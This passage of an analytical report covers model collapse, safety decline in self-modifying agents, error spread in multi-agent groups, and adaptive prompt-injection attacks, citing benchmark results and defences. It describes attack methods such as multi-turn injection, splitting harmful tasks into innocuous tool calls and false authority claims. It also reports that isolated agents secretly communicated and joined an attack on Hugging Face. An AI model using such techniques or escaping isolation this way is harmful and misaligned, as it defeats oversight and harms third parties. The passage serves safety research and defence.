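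Averages across runs can also mislead. In the corrected normal example, the variance shrinks to zero and the mean settles in each run, but the expected squared distance from the original distribution grows without limit because of a few extreme runs. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues for judging collapse by behavior in a single run, since developers can't afford to train many series of large models and average the results. Single-run behavior is also a more useful basis for a stability claim than an average.

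More recent theory supports accumulation under certain conditions. *Context Collapse* (2026) extends the regression result from averages to individual runs. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions, maximum-likelihood models can avoid collapse even as the share of real data approaches zero, if each round has enough samples. It also gives artificial cases where these assumptions fail and collapse happens arbitrarily fast.

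A small share of fresh data does not always prevent drift. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) studies diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step. With 10% fresh data in each round, their output drifted further and further from the target, whereas the normal distribution above kept 95% of its variance. The normal example has only sampling error, but diffusion models have other errors too. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) shows that one of these, truncation error, is enough to cause drift.

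*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable when models train exclusively on synthetic data, which seems true of closed loops but not in general. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) finds that a model can learn entirely from another model's output without collapsing if the other model draws only on stable sources. According to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), stability depends on the quality of the first model, the share of real data retained and the growth of the training set.

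Developers' real datasets probably lie between replacement and pure accumulation. *ForTIFAI* (2025) tests a case closer to this, in which the dataset keeps growing but the share of real data falls from 100% to 15% over six stages. The language models in the two 2024 experiments had at most 125 million parameters, so we can't infer from those results how quickly a frontier model would degrade.

### Propose, test, keep, repeat

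Unlike an agent that only rereads its notes, a self-modifying agent changes its own parts. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, divide these parts into the model's weights, the memory, the tools and the workflow, which is the sequence of steps the agent follows. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) uses the same four categories. One round of self-modification is

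θ′ = f(θ, τ, r),

where θ is the current set of parts, τ is the trajectory of the latest task and r is the feedback on it. In a typical cycle, the agent proposes a change, tests the changed version, keeps it if the score improves, and starts again from there.

This cycle protects only what the test measures. Suppose the refund agent writes 20 versions of its instructions every night and keeps the one that gets the best customer ratings. Suppose ratings correlate at −0.3 with compliance with the refund policy, because customers like refunds they aren't entitled to. If the ratings are normally distributed, the best of 20 is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. Compliance therefore falls by an average of 0.3 × 1.87 = 0.56 standard deviations on the first night. If the new versions vary in the same way on later nights, compliance falls by as much again each night while the ratings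 keep improving.

Even without a correlation, nothing corrects random changes in compliance, so they add up, as disturbances do in the scalar example at a = 1. An agent that already follows the policy 99% of the time has almost no room to improve, so random changes are more likely to lower its compliance than raise it.

Shao and colleagues used a search program to optimise a workflow for Qwen2.5-72B over 20 rounds, guided only by the workflow's score on a set of programming problems. They then asked both versions of the workflow to write malicious code. The original refused 36.3% of these requests, and the optimised one refused 5.6%.

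The new workflow looked harmless. It generated three answers and tended to choose a detailed one, even if it contained malicious code. If the three attempts were independent and the workflow returned a refusal only when all three were refusals, the refusal rate would fall from 36.3% to 4.8% (0.363³), close to the measured value. Attempts at the same request are unlikely to be independent, so this is at most part of the explanation.

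### Declines that came gradually or all at once

Shao and colleagues found safety losses in all four kinds of self-modification. Models that trained themselves on coding tasks they invented gradually became less safe over 200 training steps, even when the tasks contained nothing explicitly harmful.

A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through three rounds of software repairs and saved the strategies it learned to memory. With these strategies in its context, it refused 54.4% of requests for malicious code, down from 99.4%, although its weights had not changed. This comparison doesn't show how much of the drop came from the advice in the strategies and how much from having more text about coding in the context.

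In another test, a customer-service agent built on Qwen2.5-72B stayed safe for dozens of simulated interactions, then suddenly became unsafe at round 60. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and learned to associate refunds with good ratings. The safety check used only ten questions, so the exact size of the jump is uncertain, but a trial that ended at round 50 would have missed it.

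Liu, Yu and colleagues repeated the memory and tool experiments on 11 newer models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a February 2026 report from Shanghai AI Laboratory. The memory test had 40 cases in four areas. Each case gave the agent a record of past actions and feedback, followed by a new request. The table shows the average percentage of unsafe responses across the 11 models. In the last column, the prompt also included a safety warning.

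| Area | No memory | With memory | With memory and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 48 | 81 | 54 |
| Customer service | 1 | 89 | 80 |
| Medicine | 0 | 64 | 55 |
| Finance | 1 | 32 | 24 |

Only one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking turned on, gave no unsafe responses in any condition. In customer service, the other ten models' rates of unsafe responses rose from 0–10% without memory to 90–100% with it. The sales results are weaker evidence because the models were often unsafe there even without memory. The researchers also designed the cases, so the results show how strongly a misleading record can influence an agent, but not how often an agent would accumulate one in normal use.

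In 25 of the tool experiments' cases, an agent made a tool for a harmless task and later faced a similar but sensitive one. Depending on the model, it reused the tool unsafely in 24% to 56% of cases. In another 371 cases, agents could adopt public code containing hidden malicious instructions, and did so 82% to 95% of the time. Liu and colleagues report a baseline failure rate of zero for both, but an agent that can't store or adopt tools has little opportunity to fail in these ways. Sonnet 4.5 had resisted the misleading memories but failed in 40% of the reuse cases and 86% of the malicious-code cases, so safety under one kind of self-modification is poor evidence of safety under another.

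Self-modification doesn't always reduce safety. Liu and colleagues also ran OpenClaw agents, which can edit their own core instructions, for 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They then gave one agent's rewritten instructions to four models and tried 30 prompt injections on each. The attack success rate fell from 53% to 33% for Qwen3-32B and from 23% to 13% for DeepSeek-V3.2. For each of the other two models, one fewer injection succeeded. Many popular posts on the site were about security, which may be why the agents became more cautious. Posts praising unconditional trust might have had the opposite effect.

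### Safeguards with and without evidence

Including fixed outside data in training is the best-tested safeguard for systems that learn from their own output, since both 2024 studies compared training with and without the original data. For agents that modify themselves, most of the evidence is about warnings and repairs after the fact, and it is mixed.

Shao and colleagues gave one self-trained model extra safety training, which raised its safe-response rate from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, but the rate had been 99.4% before the agent had any memories. Adding a safety instruction to the optimised workflow raised its refusal rate only from 5.6% to 13.1%.

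Warnings about outside code worked much better for some models than for others. In tests by Liu and colleagues, a warning cut Gemini-3-Pro's rate of adopting malicious code from 95% to 3% and Sonnet 4.5's from 86% to 3%, but Kimi-K2's only from 88% to 87%. The same warning had no effect on Sonnet 4.5's unsafe reuse of its own tools.

Shao and colleagues propose scanning every new tool for vulnerabilities and having a separate model check it again before each reuse, but they did not test this. The two studies also give no direct evidence on whether held-out safety tests or rollback would help. Both teams used safety tests to measure the damage but not to decide which changes the agent could keep, and neither restored an earlier version when safety fell.

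A held-out test could still miss a gradual decline if it compares each version only with the one before. Suppose the shop rejects any change that lowers the refusal rate by a full percentage point. Fifty changes that each lower it by 0.9 points would all pass, and together they would lower it by 45 points. Comparing every version with the original would reveal the decline. The shop would also need to replace the test questions from time to time, because an agent that keeps only changes that pass a fixed test may adapt to that test.

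Rollback would suit sudden failures like the one at round 60, if the shop had saved a version from before the misleading refund. It would have to restore everything the agent can edit. The OpenClaw agents stored what they learned in six forms, including logs, Python code and their core instructions, so restoring only the instructions could leave the cause in place.

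## Groups of agents and the spread of errors

The shop could also divide its refund work among several agents, with one checking the delivery, another applying the policy and a third working out the amount. A single model tends to build on its own mistakes, and in a group each agent can build on the others' mistakes too. An agent that reads "the parcel never arrived" usually can't tell whether the statement came from a tracking record or a guess.

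Dividing the work can also help, because a second agent may notice an error that the first one missed. Which effect is stronger depends partly on which agents read which messages.

### One false statement in four layouts

Suppose five agents handle a claim from a customer whose jacket is too small. One misreads the tracking record and writes that the parcel never arrived.

If the agents are independent, each settles the whole claim alone and a program combines the five answers. No other agent reads the false statement. A majority vote would probably discard it, but a program that pastes the answers together would keep it.

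In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next. If the second agent makes the mistake, the third, fourth and fifth all work from it. The first agent had evidence that the parcel arrived, because it read the customer's complaint about the size, but the later agents don't send their work back to it.

In a hub, or star, layout, a coordinator hands out tasks to workers and collects their results. The workers don't read each other's messages, so a worker's false statement reaches the others only if the coordinator accepts and repeats it. If the coordinator makes the mistake, every worker can receive it with their next instructions.

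In a mesh, every agent reads every message. Four agents see the false statement at once, and any of them might object to it or repeat it. Once two or three have repeated it, it can look as if several agents have confirmed it, although they all got it from the same misreading.

*Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) describes this trade-off in general terms. Dense links spread errors quickly, while sparse links slow them but make them harder for the group to correct. The paper is a taxonomy without experiments, so it can't show which effect is stronger in practice.

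### When an error grows

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model the spread of a false statement much like that of an infection. Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i relies on the statement in round t. The rate of spread, β, is the probability that a message from an agent that relies on the statement leads a reader to adopt it. The rate of correction, δ, is the probability that an agent drops the statement in a given round, whether by checking a source, correcting itself or forgetting. In the matrix A, the entry in row i and column j is 1 if agent i reads agent j's messages and 0 if it doesn't.

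An agent that reads several affected agents has several chances to adopt the error. With β = 0.1 and two such agents, the probability is 1 − 0.9² = 19%. While few agents rely on the statement, these chances nearly add up, and the model simplifies to

s(t+1) ≈ ((1 − δ)I + βA)s(t),

where s is the list of all the agents' probabilities and I is the identity matrix. This is the scalar example with a matrix in place of a. Its long-run growth factor is 1 − δ + βρ(A), where ρ(A) is the spectral radius of the map of links. The condition for early growth is therefore

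βρ(A) > δ.

For n agents, ρ(A) is n − 1 in a full mesh and √(n − 1) in a star whose links run both ways. It is 0 for independent agents and for a one-way chain, because nothing returns to its source.

For five agents with β = 0.1 and δ = 0.3, βρ(A) is 0.4 in the mesh, so the error grows by 10% per round. In the star, βρ(A) is 0.2, so the error eventually shrinks by 10% per round. The table shows the expected number of agents relying on the statement under the linear model if exactly one does at the start.

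| Layout and starting point | ρ(A) | After 1 round | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | 0 | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| One-way chain, first agent | 0 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Star, a worker | 2 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| Star, the hub | 2 | 1.10 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| Full mesh, any agent | 4 | 1.10 | 1.61 | 2.59 |

An error that starts at the hub grows at first, even though the star network is below the threshold. After ten rounds it still affects twice as many agents as an error that starts with a worker. The spectral radius is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

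The later figures for the mesh are too high because the linear model lets the error spread to agents that already have it. Xie and colleagues' full model corrects for this, and with these rates the number of agents with the error settles at about 1.1 out of five. Crossing the threshold here means the error persists in the group without spreading to most of the agents.

Size matters as well. At these rates, a mesh crosses the threshold with five agents and a star only with eleven.

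### Fitting the model to real groups

The worked example assumes that β stays the same when the layout changes. To estimate β, Xie and colleagues ran groups of five agents for five rounds, 20 times per layout. They gave one agent a random codeword and counted how many agents' outputs contained it. They chose the β and δ that best reproduced the results. The fourth column below multiplies the fitted β by the spectral radius of each layout.

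| Layout | Fitted β | Fitted δ | βρ(A) | Agents with the codeword at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way star | 0.67 | 0.000 | 1.34 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 92% |
| Full mesh | 0.37 | 0.025 | 1.48 | 98% |

The rate of spread, β, clearly depends on more than the model. One possible reason is that an agent in a chain reads one message while an agent in a mesh reads four, so each message has less influence in the mesh. βρ(A) is almost the same in the star and the mesh, although ρ(A) is twice as large in the mesh, so holding β constant exaggerated the difference between them.

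A more serious problem with the threshold is that it describes what happens in the long run. The chain has ρ(A) = 0, which puts it below the threshold for any β, yet the codeword reached 92% of the agents. The experiment lasted five rounds, and with δ at 0.005, an agent's probability of keeping the codeword takes about 138 rounds to halve. A chain can fail long before its spectral radius matters, like the matrix in the first section whose disturbance grew before it shrank. For a refund claim that passes through five agents once, the chance of error at each handover is a better guide.

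These fits are also weak evidence for the model itself. Each curve had only four points, and the model had two adjustable parameters. The fit gave every agent the same initial probability of having the codeword, so it ignored where the codeword had entered. Because a codeword has no meaning, agents had no reason to reject it, so a fitted δ near zero is little evidence of how well they would correct a false claim.

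When Xie and colleagues fitted the model to logs of runs with planted false claims, the match was looser, with a mean squared error averaging 0.029, compared with less than 0.002 for the layouts in the table. The same layout, a star, also gave very different results in LangGraph and CrewAI, two frameworks for building groups of agents. The fitted β was 0.47 for LangGraph and 0.22 for CrewAI, and the false claim reached the final result in nearly all of LangGraph's runs but 42% of CrewAI's. The researchers treat the threshold as a heuristic for early analysis, not as a calibrated predictor of risk.

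In a further experiment, Xie and colleagues used a plausible statement, an outdated notice that a data source had moved. They tested six frameworks, with three or four agents per group, and put the notice in one agent's system instructions. In five frameworks, every agent had adopted the notice by the end of every run. In the sixth, an average of 89% had. The notice spread even though several groups included a reviewer. But models learn to follow their system instructions, so agents might be less likely to adopt a mistake from an ordinary message.

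The paper also argues that an error becomes harder to remove as later work builds on it. That is plausible, but its evidence is the number of rounds that contained the error before a correction arrived. This number rose from 1.0 when the correction came at step 2 to 3.9 when it came at step 6, but it would rise with delay even if every correction worked perfectly.

### Do groups get more tasks right?

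A layout that spreads planted errors might still do better overall if its agents catch enough of their own errors. Researchers tested this in a controlled comparison of 260 combinations of model, task and layout. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the strongest.

The study compared a single agent with four kinds of group: independent agents, a hub with workers, a mesh whose agents debated in rounds, and a hybrid that added some links between workers to the hub. None of the groups was arranged as a chain. The single agent and the groups had matched reasoning budgets, so each member of a group could do less than the single agent.

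The table covers five of the six sets of tasks. It gives the single agent's success rate and the relative change for three kinds of group.

| Task | Single agent | Independent | Hub | Mesh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% | +75% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% | 0% | +9% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% | −1% | +6% |
| Software repair | 52% | −15% | −3% | −5% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −50% | −42% |

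The type of task mattered more than the layout of the group. Financial analysis divides easily, since one agent can read company filings while another reads the news. Crafting an object in Minecraft takes a short series of steps, each dependent on the last, so dividing it added messages without saving any work. Across all tasks and kinds of group, the average result was 0.3% worse than a single agent's. The software figures are the least certain in the table because each combination was tested on only 20 tasks.

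The statistically strongest finding was that groups offer little benefit once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and single agents have improved since, so groups may now help with fewer of these tasks.

Later work often quotes two other figures from this comparison, that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and that a hub amplifies them 4.4 times. These can't be ratios of failed tasks, because single agents failed 53% of the time on average and a group could fail at most about twice as often.

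The current version of the analysis separates two measures. Task-level amplification is the group's failure rate divided by the single agent's, which the researchers put at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. Their overall success rates give slightly lower ratios, 1.18 for independent agents and 1.01 for a hub. The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 are trace-level amplification, an estimate of how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the logs. The mesh scored 7.8 on this measure. Independent agents never read each other's messages, so 17.2 can't describe errors passing between them. Once the researchers accounted for other features of the groups, trace-level amplification did not significantly predict success on its own.

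The hub does better than independent agents on both measures, but the task-level difference is modest. Part of that difference arises because the program joined the independent agents' outputs without comparing them or taking a vote, so the results aren't evidence against majority voting. However, Sinha and colleagues found that voting barely improved a model's running totals.

### A hub can check errors and spread them

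The comparison suggests that a hub limits the spread of errors, but Xie and colleagues found that a hub can also spread them to every agent. The results are compatible because the errors started in different places.

Xie and colleagues planted the same kind of error with either the coordinator or a worker. An error planted with the coordinator reached 100% of agents in both CrewAI and LangGraph, while one planted with a worker reached 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph. In the comparison of 260 combinations, errors arose naturally and could start with any agent. Most agents in a hub layout are workers, and the coordinator cross-checked their output before combining it.

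The low figures for workers may overstate how well the coordinators filtered. If these groups had four agents, as in the earlier experiment, a single affected worker would make up 25% of the group. Averages of 10% to 16% suggest that the worker given the planted statement often didn't repeat it or never got a turn.

Both effects can occur in one system. Suppose a coordinator and four workers each make a false statement in 2% of cases, and the coordinator lets through one in five of the workers' false statements. Workers' errors then spread in about 1.6% of cases (4 × 2% × 0.2), and the coordinator's own errors add another 2%, for a total of about 3.6%, compared with about 10% if the coordinator checked nothing. The coordinator stops almost two-thirds of the errors that would have spread, but it is the source of more than half of those that remain.

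The next improvement would therefore be to check the coordinator. A second model may not be enough, because supervising models can share the faults of the agents they monitor, as Bisconti and colleagues point out. Checking against an order record or a tracking service is less likely to repeat the misreading.

The check must also be able to block a message. Xie and colleagues built a filter that sits between agents, splits each message into separate claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. It sends contradicted claims back for rewriting and can look up uncertain ones. In tests with planted false claims, the strictest version kept the error out of the final result in 94% of runs, compared with 32% when agents only reviewed their own messages. In a separate test, removing the blocking step but keeping the checks cut the success rate to 3.1%, barely above the 2.2% for groups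 with no defence.

The strictest filter used about 4.5 times as many tokens as self-review for each usable result without the error. It also had a knowledge base the researchers built for the purpose. The shop has a similar source for orders and payments, but not for a customer's account of how a jacket tore.

### Links that nobody planned

All these calculations depend on the map of links, which must include every route by which one agent's text can reach another, including routes nobody intended for messages. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work in isolation during a cybersecurity test in July 2026 found a way to communicate. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the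 road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents pooled their discoveries and adopted goals from one another. Many kept going because they shared a false belief about how the test would grade them, and the attack did not improve their scores.

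## Attackers who adapt to the system's answers

Most of the disturbances so far were accidents. The refund agent's hostile customer chooses each one in light of the agent's last answer.

This makes average behaviour a poor guide. Suppose there are 10,000 ways to word a demand for an undeserved refund, and the agent wrongly pays out on five of them. A trial with 1,000 customers who each pick a wording at random has a 61% chance of finding no failure. An attacker who tries 50 wordings at random has a 2.5% chance of success. But if each answer lets the attacker rule out half of the remaining wordings while keeping the five that work, almost only those five remain after 11 answers. Real answers are rarely so informative, but even weak hints can make a rare failure easy to find.

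With the matrix in the first section, an opponent could likewise use only the disturbance (0, 1), which grows. Random noise also contains some of (1, 0), which shrinks immediately.

A fixed attack uses inputs written in advance, often for another system. A repeated attack makes several attempts but ignores the system's answers. An adaptive attacker uses those answers to change the next attempt. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defences. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but adaptive attacks beat most of the 12 more than 90% of the time.

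The outcome may also depend on whether the attempts share a session. If the customer sends all forty messages in one chat, the agent's context includes the earlier refusals, and it may become more cautious or gradually give in. If the customer opens forty chats, the agent starts each one with no record of the others, but the customer still remembers the earlier attempts.

### Learning and persistence

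Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, tested attacks spread over many sessions. They used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as both attackers and defenders in 21 scenarios. In one scenario, the defender is a coding assistant with a previous user's password in its context. In another, the defender decides whether a conference should accept a paper. They ran five contests for each scenario and pairing of attacker and defender, for a total of 945.

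Each contest lasted up to 15 rounds and ended as soon as the attacker succeeded. The attacker saw its earlier attempts, the defender's replies and feedback from the program that scored them. The defender saw only the current input. The table shows the percentage of contests the attacker had won by each round.

| Defender | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
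| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0 | 3.8 | 4.1 | 7.3 | 7.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 9.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0 | 5.1 | 7.3 | 13.0 | 16.8 |

A test that stopped after one round would have found almost nothing. However, the totals after 15 rounds don't show that the attackers learned anything. If each attempt has the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

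P(k) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Setting P(15) to the totals in the table gives p = 0.55% for Opus, 0.7% for GPT-5.4 and 1.2% for Gemini. An attacker who learned nothing but had these chances of success in each round would have reached the same totals by round 15.

The timing of the successes is more informative. Across all 945 contests, the attackers won 3 in the first round and 32 in the next two. If the chance of success had been the same in every round and the final total unchanged, they would have won about 8 and 15. A mixture of easy and hard scenarios can't explain this early rise, because it would make the success rate per round fall, as in the hazard-rate example. The attempts must have improved after the first round. The attackers might have learned from the first reply, or they might have planned from the start to open with a cautious attempt.

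A separate control tested the value of the attacker's history more directly. In three scenarios where attacks had worked more often than average, attackers with access to their history won 13 of 36 contests, while those without it won none of 36. Both groups had 15 attempts each. The 95% interval for the success rate without history extends up to 9.6%, about a quarter of the 36% achieved with history. Repeated attempts alone therefore seem to explain only a small part of the attackers' success in these scenarios.

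In the control, attackers without history can't see the defender's answers or their own earlier attempts, so they may keep repeating the same idea. The result could therefore reflect learning from the defender's answers or merely avoiding repetition. A third group of attackers that saw their own attempts but not the answers would help to separate these explanations. The sample was also small, and 11 of the 13 successes came from one attacking model, Opus.

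### The choice of attacker

The attacker made at least as much difference as the defender. Over the 945 contests, Opus won 17% as an attacker, Gemini 12% and GPT-5.4 5%. Jain and colleagues point out that a model may refuse to write some attacks, so a low success rate can reflect the attacker's limits rather than the defender's strength.

They also pooled the three attackers' results, which included 25 distinct successful inputs against Opus, 30 against GPT-5.4 and 53 against Gemini. That is 1.7 to 2.2 times as many as the best single attacker found, but the pooled results came from three times as many contests. No successful input appeared twice, so every success added to the count, and one attacker with three times the contests would also have found more.

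The number of scenarios in which at least one attack worked is a better measure of what using different attackers adds. The best single attacker succeeded in 7 scenarios against Opus, 8 against GPT-5.4 and 9 against Gemini. At least one of the three attackers succeeded in 7, 9 and 12 respectively. Pooling the attackers exposed more kinds of weakness in Gemini but no additional ones in Opus, at least with five contests per pair.

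Opus and Gemini also have opposite weaknesses that the overall rates don't show. In a larger repeat of the password scenario, attackers beat Opus in 30 of 60 contests and Gemini in 3 of 60. In the conference scenario, where the attacker claimed false authority, they beat Opus in none of 60 and Gemini in 26 of 60. Jain and colleagues repeated these scenarios because the first results had differed so much, but the differences persisted. A shop choosing a model for its refund agent would need to know which scenario its own task more closely resembles.

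Jain and colleagues measured how well successful attacks work when they no longer adapt by replaying the inputs from 62 contests that the attacker had won. These inputs succeeded against the original defender in 67% of trials and against the other two defenders in 12%. A fixed list of attacks collected from one model can therefore make another look much safer than it is. Success against other defenders varied widely. Inputs that had beaten GPT-5.4 succeeded against Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while inputs that had beaten Gemini succeeded against GPT-5.4 in 6 of 114.

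### A warning about where text came from

A simple remedy is to tell the model which parts of its input to trust. Jain and colleagues added one paragraph about the origin of data to the defender's instructions, telling the defender to rely on the main part of the input when a later addition contradicted it. With Opus as the attacker, successful attacks in six scenarios fell from 110 of 270 (41%) to 70 of 270 (26%).

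| Scenario | Successes before (of 45) | Successes after (of 45) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting a conference paper | 13 | 0 |
| Setting a price in a game | 10 | 0 |
| Rating a supplier's security | 6 | 1 |
| Extracting tasks from a meeting | 30 | 23 |
| Approving code | 33 | 28 |
| Protecting a previous user's password | 18 | 18 |

More than half of the improvement came from the first two scenarios, in which the attacker falsely claimed authority. Only Gemini had been vulnerable in those two, and it accounted for 31 of the 40 successes that the paragraph prevented. The changes in the other four scenarios are small enough to be due to chance. The password result is unsurprising, because the paragraph contains nothing about keeping secrets.

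The paragraph might also block legitimate changes. If the refund agent learned to distrust every late addition, it might reject a corrected delivery record as well as a forged one. In a small test of ordinary requests, a judging model rated 22 of 30 responses helpful without the paragraph and 23 of 30 with it. The test's ten topics are too few to rule out a loss of helpfulness, especially if few of them involved a genuine correction.

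The software around a model can make a larger difference. In a competition that Jain and colleagues organised, 20 teams built defences around the same open model, gpt-oss-20b. Excluding two systems that often crashed, attack success rates ranged from 8.5% to 32.2%. The system with the lowest of these rates still answered 98% of ordinary requests satisfactorily at the first attempt, so it wasn't safer merely because it refused everything.

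### Attacks within a session

When a defender remembers the conversation, an attacker's earlier failures can make its later attempts less likely to succeed. In another control by Jain and colleagues, Opus won 31 of 54 contests against defenders that started fresh each round and 17 of 54 against defenders that kept their history. Most of the difference came from the scenario about extracting tasks from a meeting, where successes fell from 13 of 18 to 1 of 18. Successes fell only from 13 to 11 in the password scenario and stayed at 5 in the conference scenario.

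The attacker in that comparison still had instructions for attacking separate sessions. With instructions suited to a continuing conversation, it did even worse, winning 8 of 54. Memory therefore seems to have helped these defenders. But a conversation can also help the attacker by letting it split a forbidden task into parts.

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLAB*, tested this with 644 harmful tasks in 28 simulated environments, such as online shops and office software. Their five types of attack gradually persuade the agent, split a harmful task into steps, shift its goal, insert a second task or plant false entries in its memory. One model plans the attack, a second carries it out and adjusts it to the agent's responses, and a third judges whether it worked.

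The agents used GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.1 and Qwen-3, all now older models. The table compares the success rates, in per cent, of attacks that insert a second task with a single fixed message and attacks that do so over up to five turns.

| Agent's model | One fixed message | Up to five adaptive turns |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 81.9 | 93.1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.7 | 86.8 |
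| GPT-4o | 62.5 | 79.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.0 | 43.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.1 | 21.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

GPT-5.1 would have looked almost immune in a single-message test. The comparison changes both the number of turns and the method of writing the attack, so it can't show which mattered more. Jiang and colleagues therefore varied them separately for GPT-4o and Qwen-3. The success rate for inserting a task rose to about 80% for GPT-4o by five turns and levelled off at about 90% for Qwen-3 by three. Extra rounds of optimising the attack brought smaller, more gradual gains. A higher turn limit gives the attacker more chances and would almost always raise the success rate, so the size and speed of the increase are more informative than the fact that it occurred.

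Claude Sonnet 4.5's zero applies only to that type of attack. Attacks that split a harmful task into tool calls that each looked harmless succeeded 73% of the time against Sonnet 4.5 and 95% against GPT-5.1. OpenAI's older safeguards, which judged actions one at a time, had a similar weakness. A safety reminder in the system prompt cut the success rate of gradual persuasion against Sonnet 4.5 from 27% to 7%, but split tasks still succeeded 58% of the time.

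### Current prompt-injection rates

Some developers now publish attack success rates by number of attempts in their system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The rates have fallen quickly. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred.

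The newest figures come from a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Participants in public competitions wrote prompt injections against frontier models, and Gray Swan kept those that also worked on other models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, uses 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. The earlier edition that Anthropic used in July had 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. The table gives the percentage chance of at least one success.

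| Edition | Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| September | Claude Opus 5 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| September | Claude Fable 5 | 0.6 | 4.9 | 6.5 |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 0.2 | not given | 2.0 |
| July | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5 | not given | 5.5 |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1 | not given | 20.0 |

The best model from another developer in the September edition, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% at 15 attempts, and most of the others had rates between 24% and 53%. The comparison is limited because Anthropic tested its models without their dedicated defences against prompt injection, while the other developers' public services may have had such defences turned on. The attacks are also a fixed collection, so the results at 15 attempts show the effect of repeated attacks but not of attacks adapted to the model under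 test.

Opus 5's rate at 15 attempts more than doubled between the two editions. Gray Swan had added new attacks and scenarios, and the test conditions had also changed. A rate like 2.0% therefore depends on the set of attacks as well as the model, and can go out of date even if the model doesn't change.

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, sees the July results as progress in blocking specific cases but maintains that nobody can prevent prompt injection in general. The results fit that view, though a falling rate on any benchmark can't settle whether general prevention is possible.

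### Attempts and scenarios

If every attack attempt had the same independent 3.1% chance of succeeding against GPT-5.6 Sol, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 38% of the time. The measured rate was 20%, probably because the risk varies between scenarios. For example, if each attempt had a 14% chance of success in 22% of scenarios and no chance in the rest, the success rate would be 3.1% for one attempt and about 20% for fifteen. An attacker who could choose the task would then succeed much more often than these averages.

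In July, Anthropic reported a test in which an adaptive attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios where Opus 5 operated a computer through its screen. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded. All of them were in the same scenario, where the success rate was therefore about 7.5%.

Anthropic tests coding agents with an attacker that Gray Swan trains on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models and does not retrain for new ones. The attacker makes 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios with at least one success. Probes are programs that check the results of tool calls for injected instructions before the model acts on them.

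| Model, with thinking | July, no probes | September, no probes | September, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | not tested | 9.26%, 31 | 2.05%, 18 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56%, 13 | 2.68%, 27 | 0.39%, 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31%, 7 | 0.30%, 7 | 0.09%, 5 |

Probes stopped more than three-quarters of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded against Fable 5.1, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 18 scenarios, down from 31 without probes. The share of attempts stopped matters more when attackers get one try each, and the number of scenarios with at least one success matters more when one attacker can keep trying. Fable 5.1 had the lowest attack success rate in the September benchmark but a much higher rate than Sonnet 5 in this test, so the ranking of models depends on the attacker.

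Opus 5's coding results were also considerably worse in September. This may be partly because safety classifiers could by then pass a request to the older Opus 4.8, which had failed on 7.03% of attempts in July. Anthropic found that this switch didn't weaken its models on the Gray Swan benchmark, but the coding attacker had trained on earlier Claude models and might do better against one of them.

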